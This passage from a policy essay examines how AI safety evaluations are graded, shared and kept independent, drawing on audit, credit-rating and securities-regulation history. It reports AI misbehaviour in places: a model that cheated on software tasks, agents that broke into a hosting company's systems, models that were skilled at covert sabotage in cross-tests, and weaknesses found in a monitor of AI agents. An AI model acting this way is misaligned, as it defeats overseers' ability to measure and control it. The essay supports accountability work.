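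Models receive one of five grades. A model earns "Excellent" if at least 99.9% of its answers are safe, and "Poor" if it gives harmful answers at least three times as often as a reference model, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). A model that gives one harmful answer in 1,000 therefore earns the same "Excellent" grade as one that gives one in 100,000.

For the first full version, MLCommons chose the developers of greatest public interest and worked with each to pick one advanced model and one cheaper one. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, it also offered to include its sponsors in the public results. If sponsors could see their grades before they decided, the results would make sponsors look safer than they are. If they had to decide first, the bias would be smaller, though a sponsor that expected a bad grade could still stay away. MLCommons has since announced a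 policy on which systems it will include.

The cross-tests gave the public much more detail. OpenAI and Anthropic ran them in early summer 2025 on publicly released models, and both published their findings on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic looked for sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with their mistakes), whistleblowing, attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests and human oversight. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

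Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models themselves, such as filters that check the models' answers. The tests therefore showed how the models behave with less protection than ordinary users have, and the failure rates do not measure how often the finished products fail. According to VentureBeat, the companies did not intend a like-for-like comparison, and most of the scenarios were unusual.

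No model appeared seriously misaligned, but the reports found faults in both companies' models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) says that OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs. The Claude models were better at subtle sabotage in a test of whether a model can secretly do harm while carrying out a task. The published criticism is evidence that the two companies had not agreed, at least in 2025, to keep quiet about each other's failures.

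One friendly exchange can't show what would happen if the tests became routine. Each company would know that a harsh report might provoke one in return, and both might then choose gentler tests. The delay before publication also made the findings less useful to customers, because OpenAI had since launched GPT-5, which Anthropic had not tested (OpenAI, 2025).

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is the most private of these arrangements. In March 2025 all the Forum's members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, which are tricks for bypassing a model's safeguards, and threats include attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary and restricted to member companies.

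Eleven months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, among other things, and had used the agreement to develop test data and guidance on risky questions about biology and hacking. It says this helped members make their models safer, but it names no model, flaw or repair, so outsiders can't check the claim. The Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and wanted more channels to governments. By mid-2026, the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* listed no new agreement.

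The members have also used the Forum to protect their business. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* (Hindustan Times, April 2026) reported that they were sharing information about unauthorised distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the answers their models give. OpenAI confirmed that it took part. The companies argue that copied models often lack safeguards, which is a real safety concern, but the copies also undercut them on price. According to people familiar with the matter, uncertainty about antitrust law limited what the companies shared.

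Nothing in the Forum's public description stops a member from publishing flaws in its own models. But a member that learns of a competitor's flaw in confidence presumably can't warn the competitor's customers. Until the competitor fixes the flaw, confidentiality protects those customers from attackers who could use it. If the confidentiality lasts for years after the repair, it has the same effect as a promise not to publicise each other's failures, whatever the members intended.

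### Secrecy with a time limit

There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A published jailbreak helps attackers until every affected developer has blocked it, and a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could help someone build one. Published tests also lose value because developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. The experiment with Arena data shows how much that can raise a score.

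These reasons apply to the test questions and answers, but they rarely justify hiding how many tests a developer ran or whether its model failed. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), advises evaluators to disclose their methods, the model and its settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest. It also advises them to consider whether to withhold safety-critical data.

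Suppose a developer tests whether 12 versions of a model will help with biological weapons, and three fail. It could immediately publish the number of versions and failures, say which version it will release, and state whether the safeguards were on. An attacker would learn almost nothing, but readers could see that the version that passed was the best of 12. The testing body would keep the questions and the full results and show them to an outside expert. Once the developer had fixed the problem, or after 90 days at the latest, it would describe the kind of failure in general terms.

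The deadline for publishing results has to be set before anyone knows them, because a developer can always find a reason to delay. The testing body should also count the test attempts, since a developer that keeps its own count can leave some out. New models now appear every few weeks, so a summary published 90 days later may describe a model that few people still use. The number of tests and the basic result should therefore come out immediately.

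In August 2026, more than 120 organisations in an alliance led by Nvidia published plans for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Under the draft, companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence, affected organisations would get prompt warnings, and the exchange could publish reusable tests and general advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. No single company would control the findings. The listed principles do not include publishing how many incidents each company reported. Without that number, customers could learn how AI systems fail but not which companies' systems fail most often.

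## Evaluators who depend on the companies they test

An independent evaluator could tell the public what a developer's own reports leave out, such as how many versions of a model failed before one passed. But the evaluator needs the developer's permission to see unreleased models and internal records, and some evaluators also take the developer's money. This dependence gives evaluators reasons to soften their reports even if nobody asks them to.

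### What an evaluator can lose

Fees create the most familiar kind of dependence. A fixed fee doesn't depend on the findings, but an evaluator that wants more work from the same developer may fear that it won't be hired again after a harsh report. Evaluators that refuse fees often accept free computing instead. At the price Anthropic set for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, a test in which the model produced a billion tokens would cost $125,000.

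Evaluators can replace a developer's funding more easily than the access it provides. Anyone can test a released model, but only the developer can supply an unreleased one, a version without safeguards, or the full reasoning a model writes before it answers. This access usually comes with a confidentiality agreement. The more an evaluator relies on internal records, the more of its evidence the developer can keep out of the report.

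The people who do the testing also have their own interests. Many AI experts own shares in a developer, often because they used to work there. A 0.001% stake in a company worth $1 trillion is worth $10 million, and its owner would lose $500,000 if a report lowered the company's value by 5%. Other experts may hope for a job at a developer. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, but found no sign that the same analysts inflated their ratings of other companies.

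All these pressures grow when there are few developers and few evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. If one client leaves over a critical report, an accounting firm with 200 clients who pay equal fees loses 0.5% of its revenue, while an AI evaluator with five loses 20%, or 60% if two more leave. The evaluator also can't make up for lost access elsewhere, since no other company can show it OpenAI's unreleased models. Staff who want to change jobs within the field will probably apply to companies they have tested.

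The scarcity of evaluators also gives respected ones some bargaining power. A developer that has publicly promised outside scrutiny will be embarrassed to drop a well-known evaluator after a bad report, and few others could replace it. New evaluators without a reputation have much less protection.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Factory owners in Gujarat, India, had similar power over their pollution auditors. The state required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured the plant's emissions and reported them to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial in which the researchers and the regulator changed this arrangement.

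The trial covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly selected 233 for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. At the reformed plants, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. The fee was high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit. Independent technical staff then repeated the auditors' readings at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with these repeat checks.

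Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the reformed system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully at the reformed plants, so the improvement came from the incentives and not just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

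The reformed plants also reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This average effect was modest and came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator could close them or cut off their water and electricity.

This is unusually strong evidence, since chance decided which plants got the reform. But the reforms came as a package, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed. Assigning auditors at random removes their hope of repeat business, but a plant can still bribe whichever auditor arrives. Repeat checks make a false report riskier, but without random assignment the auditor would still need the plant's goodwill to get more work. The trial also covered only one state and one kind of audit, in which a second measurement could check the first. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator made random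 assignment part of its regular audit system.

### Bonds rated at the issuer's expense

Payment can also influence an honest judgement, even when nobody makes up a number. Companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate how likely they are to repay. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, but Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this gap to test whether S&P's ratings became more generous once issuers were paying.

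Before the switch, S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After it, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality, where S&P had the strongest reason to please the issuer.

S&P's way of charging was not randomly assigned, so some other change at S&P around 1974 could have contributed to the higher ratings. A change across the bond market would probably have affected Moody's too, and a general change at S&P would not easily explain why only some bonds benefited. The study is therefore good evidence that issuer payment raised ratings. It does not show that the higher ratings were less accurate, since S&P may have been too strict before.

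AI evaluators make many judgements on which honest experts can disagree, such as whether a model's odd behaviour in three tests is a warning sign or a quirk of the tests. An evaluator paid by the developer can therefore lean towards the developer without writing anything false.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of original mathematics problems. Many of the problems would take a specialist hours or days, and most were secret. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch AI first disclosed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about this support.

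In January 2025 Epoch AI explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to most of the questions and solutions. The contract barred Epoch AI from disclosing the arrangement until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this promise. But a developer can benefit from seeing a test even if it doesn't train on it, for example by choosing the version of its model that scores best. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. The gap between that score and OpenAI's 25% does not prove misconduct either, because OpenAI had used more computing power and an earlier version of o3, and the two tests covered different sets of problems.

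Epoch AI admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about OpenAI's role, and it promised to tell future contributors about funding and access from the start. It also arranged to withhold from OpenAI the solutions to 50 problems, which makes it possible to check whether access has inflated a score. Disclosure lets readers judge the result more cautiously, but Epoch AI would still have needed OpenAI's money to produce the benchmark.

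FrontierMath tests mathematical ability, so the secrecy did not hide a danger to the public. The same contract terms would be more serious for a safety benchmark. If a developer paid for a test of whether models help with biological weapons, saw most of the questions and barred the evaluator from disclosing either fact, its competitors and the public would treat a passing result as independent evidence of safety.

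### What METR can publish

METR, which has evaluated models from several large developers, takes no money from AI companies. Most of its income comes from donations, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR says it can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But it uses large numbers of free tokens from the companies it tests, and it needs those companies to grant it access.

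METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR understood informally that the teams would check only for confidential information. It says it did not change any conclusions or soften the tone at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

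The post still contained criticism after OpenAI's review. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat on METR's software tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. The cheating also made it hard to say how capable the model was. METR measures how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model can complete half the time. The result was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

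METR has been frank about less visible effects of its dependence. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that METR's need for good working relationships with companies influenced the project. METR let participants exit silently, which can mislead the public in the same way as a veto over publication. It also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and some details that supported the report's main claims were removed without a note in the text.

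Similar pressures affected the investigation of a July 2026 incident in which AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*, they spent six days there over three visits, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only after they pointed out gaps in the data.

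METR and Redwood edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and OpenAI redacted non-public information. The two groups said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they stood by their findings. They also acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents influenced what they wrote and cut. This admission is better evidence of pressure than a list of funders, although it doesn't show how much the pressure changed the report.

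One way to reduce the problem is to let the evaluator judge the redactions. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the redactions against four criteria before reviewing the report. Outsiders still could not see the missing passages, but they did not have to rely on Anthropic's word that the redactions were justified.

### Evaluators inside the companies

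In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed embedding independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator can watch a model develop, question staff and investigate why something went wrong, which is almost impossible during a short test before release.

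In the negotiations that followed, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October, according to two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but did not seek approval over the full text of reports.

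The negotiators also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The rule would protect secrets, but it would make each evaluator more dependent on a single developer and leave fewer evaluators for other developers.

Anthropic's terms with METR, announced on 15 October, come closer to the original promise. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. In the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the access fell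 well short of what Altman had promised.

| Evaluator and developer | Work and access | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access similar to employees' | No company veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
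| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers | Two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, assessing OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish some findings |

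METR, the fourth evaluator at OpenAI, is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model is trained by rewarding successful results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader survey. thezvi points out that none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

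Apollo may use information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it also means that an employee's warning may never reach the public if the proof is in records Apollo can't see. Apollo can at least say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

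Employees may be afraid to speak to evaluators. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this, and no outside body is known to have established who was right. Balesni also said that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to third parties.

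Some of the chosen evaluators also have commercial ties. Anthropic's first announced embedded evaluator was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture have had a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator should disclose when a company it tests has considered buying it.

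Early results show the value of close access. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report in October and November. By early December, there was still little public evidence of how the developers would treat a seriously damaging finding from an evaluator with inside access.

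Government investigators may be able to obtain material that evaluators cannot publish. In October the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Axios, citing one unnamed person, reported that subpoenas to third-party organisations would follow. There is no public confirmation that METR has received one. A confidentiality agreement generally does not excuse anyone from a valid subpoena, so an evaluator might have to hand over documents it had promised to keep secret. This may make developers more reluctant to show evaluators sensitive records.

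### Rules for independence

*Frontier AI Auditing* offers the most detailed set of independence rules so far. Some of its contributors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which could benefit from more demand for audits, but they also proposed restrictions on themselves. Brundage and colleagues borrowed most of the rules from finance and other industries, and acknowledged that some would be hard to apply to AI.

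| Subject | Proposed rule | Difficulty in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from one client | Avoid a share large enough to threaten independence, typically 10% or 15% of annual fees in other fields | There are few frontier developers |
| Shares | Lead auditors own no direct stake in the company they audit, and everyone else discloses theirs | Former employees may be unable to sell shares in a private company quickly |
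| Changing jobs | A cooling-off period for moves between auditors and developers, in both directions | Recent employees often know the systems best |
| Other services | Strict separation between audits and work such as consulting | Large firms sell many services to the same clients |
| Disclosure | Public registers of financial and advisory ties | Contracts can conceal even the evaluator's identity |

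Eight organisations, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, the Forum's standard, AEF-1, says that payment must not depend on the results, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence, and calls for them to choose their own methods and criteria. AEF-1 can help the Forum's members refuse bad terms together, but it can't force developers to accept its terms, because the members are evaluators.

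Some of these rules fit a small market badly, such as a limit on the share of revenue from one client. An evaluator with equal-sized clients needs at least seven of them to stay under 15% and ten to reach 10%. Only six companies signed the White House Accord. An evaluator that worked only for those six, in equal shares, would get 16.7% of its revenue from each, breaking either limit. It could take on work outside frontier AI, but that would take up scarce experts' time.

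A large consulting firm can easily meet the same limit. If Anthropic paid Accenture a hypothetical $200 million a year, that would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Accenture also makes money by helping other companies adopt Anthropic's models, and a harsh report could hurt that business. The limit should therefore cover all income that depends on the developer, and the people who run the joint business should have no say in the report or its authors' pay.

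Strict rules on shares and previous jobs can also leave nobody to do the work. Suppose ten people are qualified to investigate how a model hides its intentions. If four own shares in the developer and three others worked there within the past two years, only three remain, and they may already be busy. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task under an independent lead auditor. They recognise that the lead auditor might be in charge in name only, while a subcontractor does all the work. A lead auditor who has to sign the findings personally would have more reason to check them.

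Disclosure is the easiest rule to adopt because it excludes nobody. If OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath had been public from the start, mathematicians could have considered it when deciding whether to contribute, and readers would have treated the first o3 score with more caution. But disclosure does not give an evaluator another source of money or access, and readers still can't tell what, if anything, the evaluator left out.

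### Separating payment and choice from access

The experience in Gujarat suggests that evaluators could keep their access to developers without depending on them for money or future work. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for AI companies to pay for independent assessments through a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. For instance, a 0.1% levy on combined annual revenue of $100 billion would raise $100 million. The fund could pay evaluators the same amount whatever they found.

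Central payment is of limited use if the developers still choose who receives it. The Forum's members control its board, so a fund under the same board could give less work to evaluators that had embarrassed those members. To prevent this, a public agency or a fund with trustees independent of the developers would have to decide which evaluators qualify, and could then assign them to models at random. Brundage and colleagues also consider payment by insurers, which lose money if they underestimate a risk. They do not recommend any one method because there is little evidence on which would work best in AI.

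Random assignment needs several evaluators able to do the same job. If four are qualified to test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, a developer has a one in four chance of getting the one it prefers. If conflicts of interest rule out two of the others, the chance rises to one in two. For the rarest skills there may be only one suitable evaluator, and the developer may then depend on it as much as it depends on the developer. Random assignment also loses some of the knowledge an evaluator gains by working with the same company for years. A non-renewable assignment of two or three years would keep part of that knowledge and remove the hope of winning the next contract.

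Repeat checks may be easier for AI than for factories. A developer can save the exact version of a model and give it to another evaluator with the same tools and safeguards, whereas a factory's smoke disperses. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests without the first team knowing in advance which ones. Paying evaluators for accuracy would suit tests with a clear answer, such as how often a model completes a hacking task. It would work much less well for judging whether a model might resist human control, because there may be no correct answer to compare the judgement with until after an accident. An evaluator paid to agree with other evaluators might also learn to repeat the common view.

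None of this helps the public if the developer can suppress the report, so the contract has to settle publication rights before testing begins. The developer needs a chance to correct factual errors and protect real secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest recording its objections along with the auditor's response. A contract could give the developer 14 days to request redactions in a few defined categories. An outside expert who has seen the full text could settle any dispute. The evaluator would remain free to publish its overall conclusion and list what it could not examine. The developer could still end the work early or withdraw access after a bad report, but the evaluator could say so publicly.

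## How industry self-regulators have served or failed the public

An evaluator that depends on one developer may soften one report, but a self-regulatory organisation can go easy on a whole industry for years because its members elect its board, fund it, sit on its committees and decide which offences it pursues. The best-documented example is the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which in 2007 combined with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA, the model for several proposed AI bodies. Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme, had weaker rules and poor results on pollution. The nuclear industry's inspection body has a much better reputation, partly because its members had more to fear from each other's mistakes.

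### Quotes in eighths of a dollar

In the early 1990s, the NASD both owned and regulated Nasdaq, an electronic stock market where dealers quoted most share prices in eighths of a dollar (12.5 cents). Competing dealers, called market makers, each displayed a price at which they would buy a share (the bid) and a higher price at which they would sell it (the ask). The gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask is the inside spread, which investors pay when they buy a share and later sell it.

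Suppose the best bid is $20 and the best ask is $20.25. An investor who buys 1,000 shares and immediately sells them loses $250. If one dealer raises its bid by an eighth, to $20.125, the loss falls to $125. But if every dealer avoids odd eighths (⅛, ⅜, ⅝ and ⅞), the spread cannot be smaller than 25 cents.

*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) found almost no odd-eighth quotes for 70 of 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks, including Apple. The two finance professors had found the pattern by chance, according to Vanderbilt University's *Even Eighths Seemed Odd*. The amount of trading and other factors that usually affect spreads could not explain it, and the professors suspected that the dealers were tacitly colluding.

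Newspapers reported the study on 26 and 27 May 1994. On 27 May, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft suddenly began to use many more odd eighths, and the average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994, *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*). Apple followed on the next trading day. The dealers' costs can hardly have halved overnight. But publicity may not have been the only cause, because at a meeting on 24 May an NASD executive had urged market makers to narrow their spreads.

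### How hundreds of dealers kept to the custom

A cartel this large should have been hard to maintain. Nasdaq had 512 market makers at the end of 1995, and the average stock had eleven. The Financial Economists Roundtable, a group of senior academics, doubted that so many dealers could sustain effective collusion.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervised the NASD, investigated for almost two years and listened to thousands of hours of taped calls between traders. Its *Report Pursuant to Section 21(a)* (1996) explains why the dealers cared so much about each other's quotes. A market maker usually filled its own customers' orders at the best price on the Nasdaq screen, even if a competitor had quoted it. A dealer who narrowed the spread therefore reduced every other dealer's profit while gaining few extra customers.

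As a rule of thumb, a dealer quoted only in even eighths if its own bid and ask were at least 75 cents apart. To use odd eighths, it first had to narrow that gap, which increased its risk of trading at a loss. Before May 1994, quotes followed this pattern in more than 90% of the roughly 1,900 American stocks on Nasdaq's main list that cost over $10. A related custom discouraged dealers from improving the best price unless they would trade two to five times the minimum number of shares.

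The screen showed who had quoted each price, so other dealers could spot a breach at once. They called the offender to complain, and some refused to trade with it. Senior traders taught new ones that quoting in odd eighths was unprofessional. A trader who broke the custom might hear "You're spoiling it for everybody", according to the Justice Department (1996). Dealers could therefore detect and punish breaches quickly, as a side agreement requires, without having to meet as a group.

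The same dealers behaved differently on Instinet, a private trading system where quotes were anonymous and did not affect the prices they had to give the public. There they used odd and even eighths almost equally, and about 85% of their quotes were better than the best price on Nasdaq. So they were able to trade at finer prices but did not offer them where ordinary investors could benefit.

Some economists explained the pattern without collusion. Godek's *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* (1996) attributed it to preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a chosen dealer regardless of who quotes the best price, so a dealer gains little by improving its quote. This probably explains part of the dealers' behaviour, but not why they harassed each other.

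Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, studied stocks that moved from Nasdaq to the New York or American exchanges. Spreads narrowed sharply for stocks that dealers had quoted in even eighths, and much less for the others. If the wide spreads had reflected the real cost of trading those stocks, they should have stayed wide after the move. Barclay consulted for investors who were suing the dealers. *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?*, which examined 1,044 moves compared with Barclay's 472, objected that he had not shown that dealers deliberately avoided odd eighths. The taped calls are better evidence of intent than the prices in either study.

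### The settlement with the dealers

On 17 July 1996 the Justice Department accused 24 large market makers of fixing prices and settled with them the same day. The firms admitted nothing, and there was no trial. The department's investigators had found no sign of an explicit agreement among all the dealers in a "smoke-filled room", and the department based its case on how the dealers followed the custom and enforced it.

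The law gave the department no power to seek damages or fines in such a case. Investors sued separately, and in 1998 a federal court approved a settlement of about $1 billion in *In re Nasdaq Market-Makers Antitrust Litigation*.

The settlement with the government focused on the telephone calls. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996), each firm had to record and listen to its traders' calls for at least 3.5% of their working hours, up to 70 hours a week. Traders knew about the recordings but not when they would happen, and government lawyers could arrive unannounced to listen. Firms could not harass or refuse to trade with a dealer for narrowing a spread. Parallel behaviour alone was not a violation, so two dealers could still independently choose the same price. The recording rules were to last five years and the rest of the order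 ten.

### How market makers controlled their regulator

The NASD could have acted years earlier. In June 1990 its trading committee discussed the dealers' pricing custom, which one member called an "ethic". Two others said that dealers who narrowed a spread could expect calls asking why. The committee left the matter to a traders' trade association. In June 1992 a senior NASD executive wrote a memo reporting the absence of odd-eighth quotes and the pressure on dealers, and recommended protecting those who competed on price. Top managers received the memo but did not investigate.

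According to the SEC, the dealers influenced almost every part of the organisation. The by-laws guaranteed member firms a majority of votes on the board, although investors and listed companies also had seats. The board delegated much of its daily work to committees. Market makers dominated those dealing with trading, and individual investors had no comparable organisation.

Members also controlled discipline. The staff needed permission from a district committee of people from member firms before they could bring a case. Members then judged the case and approved any settlement. The same district committees decided who could join. A committee member might therefore help decide whether to prosecute or punish one competitor and whether to admit another.

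The NASD's enforcement suited the market makers, who disliked firms that heavily used the Small Order Execution System. This system automatically filled small orders at the displayed prices. The NASD made enforcing the system's rules a priority and set up a special telephone number for violations. In New York, its committees delayed applications from firms likely to use the system and imposed conditions that were not in the rules.

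The NASD was less strict with market makers who refused to honour their own quotes. It brought two formal cases against the larger firms for this in 1991, two in 1992, none in 1993 and two in 1994. It brought 13 in 1995, after learning that the SEC was worried. Firms that used the small-order system had filed several thousand complaints in 1994, but an NASD committee excluded most of them, without good reason, using criteria that contradicted the rules. These figures do not show how many of the complaints were justified.

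NASD staff also had commercial reasons to please members. Managers asked firms to rate the examiners who inspected them. After a disciplinary case in 1992, an executive congratulated the staff on the service they had given "our market maker customers and the individual investor". The NASD also wanted to keep companies from moving their shares to the New York Stock Exchange, and at first it treated wide spreads mainly as a reason companies might leave.

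When Christie and Schultz published their findings, the NASD publicly denied them and paid for research to discredit them. One of its contracts with an outside economist allowed it to block publication by paying $1,000. According to a memo, this was because poor results might cause bad publicity.

### The restructuring and FINRA

In August 1996 the SEC censured the NASD, which neither admitted nor denied the findings. The NASD gave people from outside the industry a majority on its main board and put regulation and the Nasdaq market into separate subsidiaries. It agreed to appoint professional hearing officers, spend an additional $100 million on enforcement and market surveillance over five years, and let its staff work independently on disciplinary matters. Industry members kept a majority on each hearing panel because the SEC still wanted their expertise.

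The SEC accepted some blame for not preventing the misconduct. Its staff had described similar practices in 1963, including dealers who ignored their own quotes and shared information about customers. In 1975, Congress greatly increased the SEC's power over self-regulatory organisations. The odd-eighths custom continued despite both, which shows that a public agency's legal power over a self-regulator does little for investors until the agency receives evidence or looks for it.

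In January 1997, the SEC also began phasing in rules that made dealers show the public some of the better prices they had previously offered only on private systems. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) found that dealers used odd price steps more often when they could quote anonymously. This suggests that some still feared retaliation years after the settlement.

FINRA kept the NASD's reforms but did not own a stock market, because the NASD had sold Nasdaq. Brokerage firms that deal with the public must normally belong to FINRA. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, puts FINRA's budget at $1.3 billion, nearly as large as the SEC's. Most of its directors must be independent of the industry. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and the firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Minor rule changes take effect immediately, but the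 SEC has 60 days to reverse them.

Thomas, a Harvard law student, defends this model as one that has learned from its scandals. For instance, FINRA set up a whistleblower office after Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. He says the SEC has repeatedly concluded that the benefits of self-regulation, such as expertise and flexibility, outweigh the risk of capture. The SEC's opinion deserves some weight, though the SEC would need far more staff to do FINRA's work itself. Thomas also reports complaints that FINRA is not transparent enough, that it spends the fines it collects, and that people under investigation lack the protection against self-incrimination they would have in a criminal case.

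The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, worries about FINRA's power over its members. Expulsion can put a brokerage out of business, so a private organisation is in effect exercising state power. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, an appeals court held at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. But each additional review makes FINRA slower and more like a government agency, and speed was one reason for having a private regulator.

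The NASD's history suggests that this loss of speed is often worth accepting. In the odd-eighths case, investors paid higher trading costs for years because the regulator was left to act on its own. A fast procedure for technical rules and a slower one for expulsions would also be compatible with the court's concern in *Alpine*.

### Responsible Care

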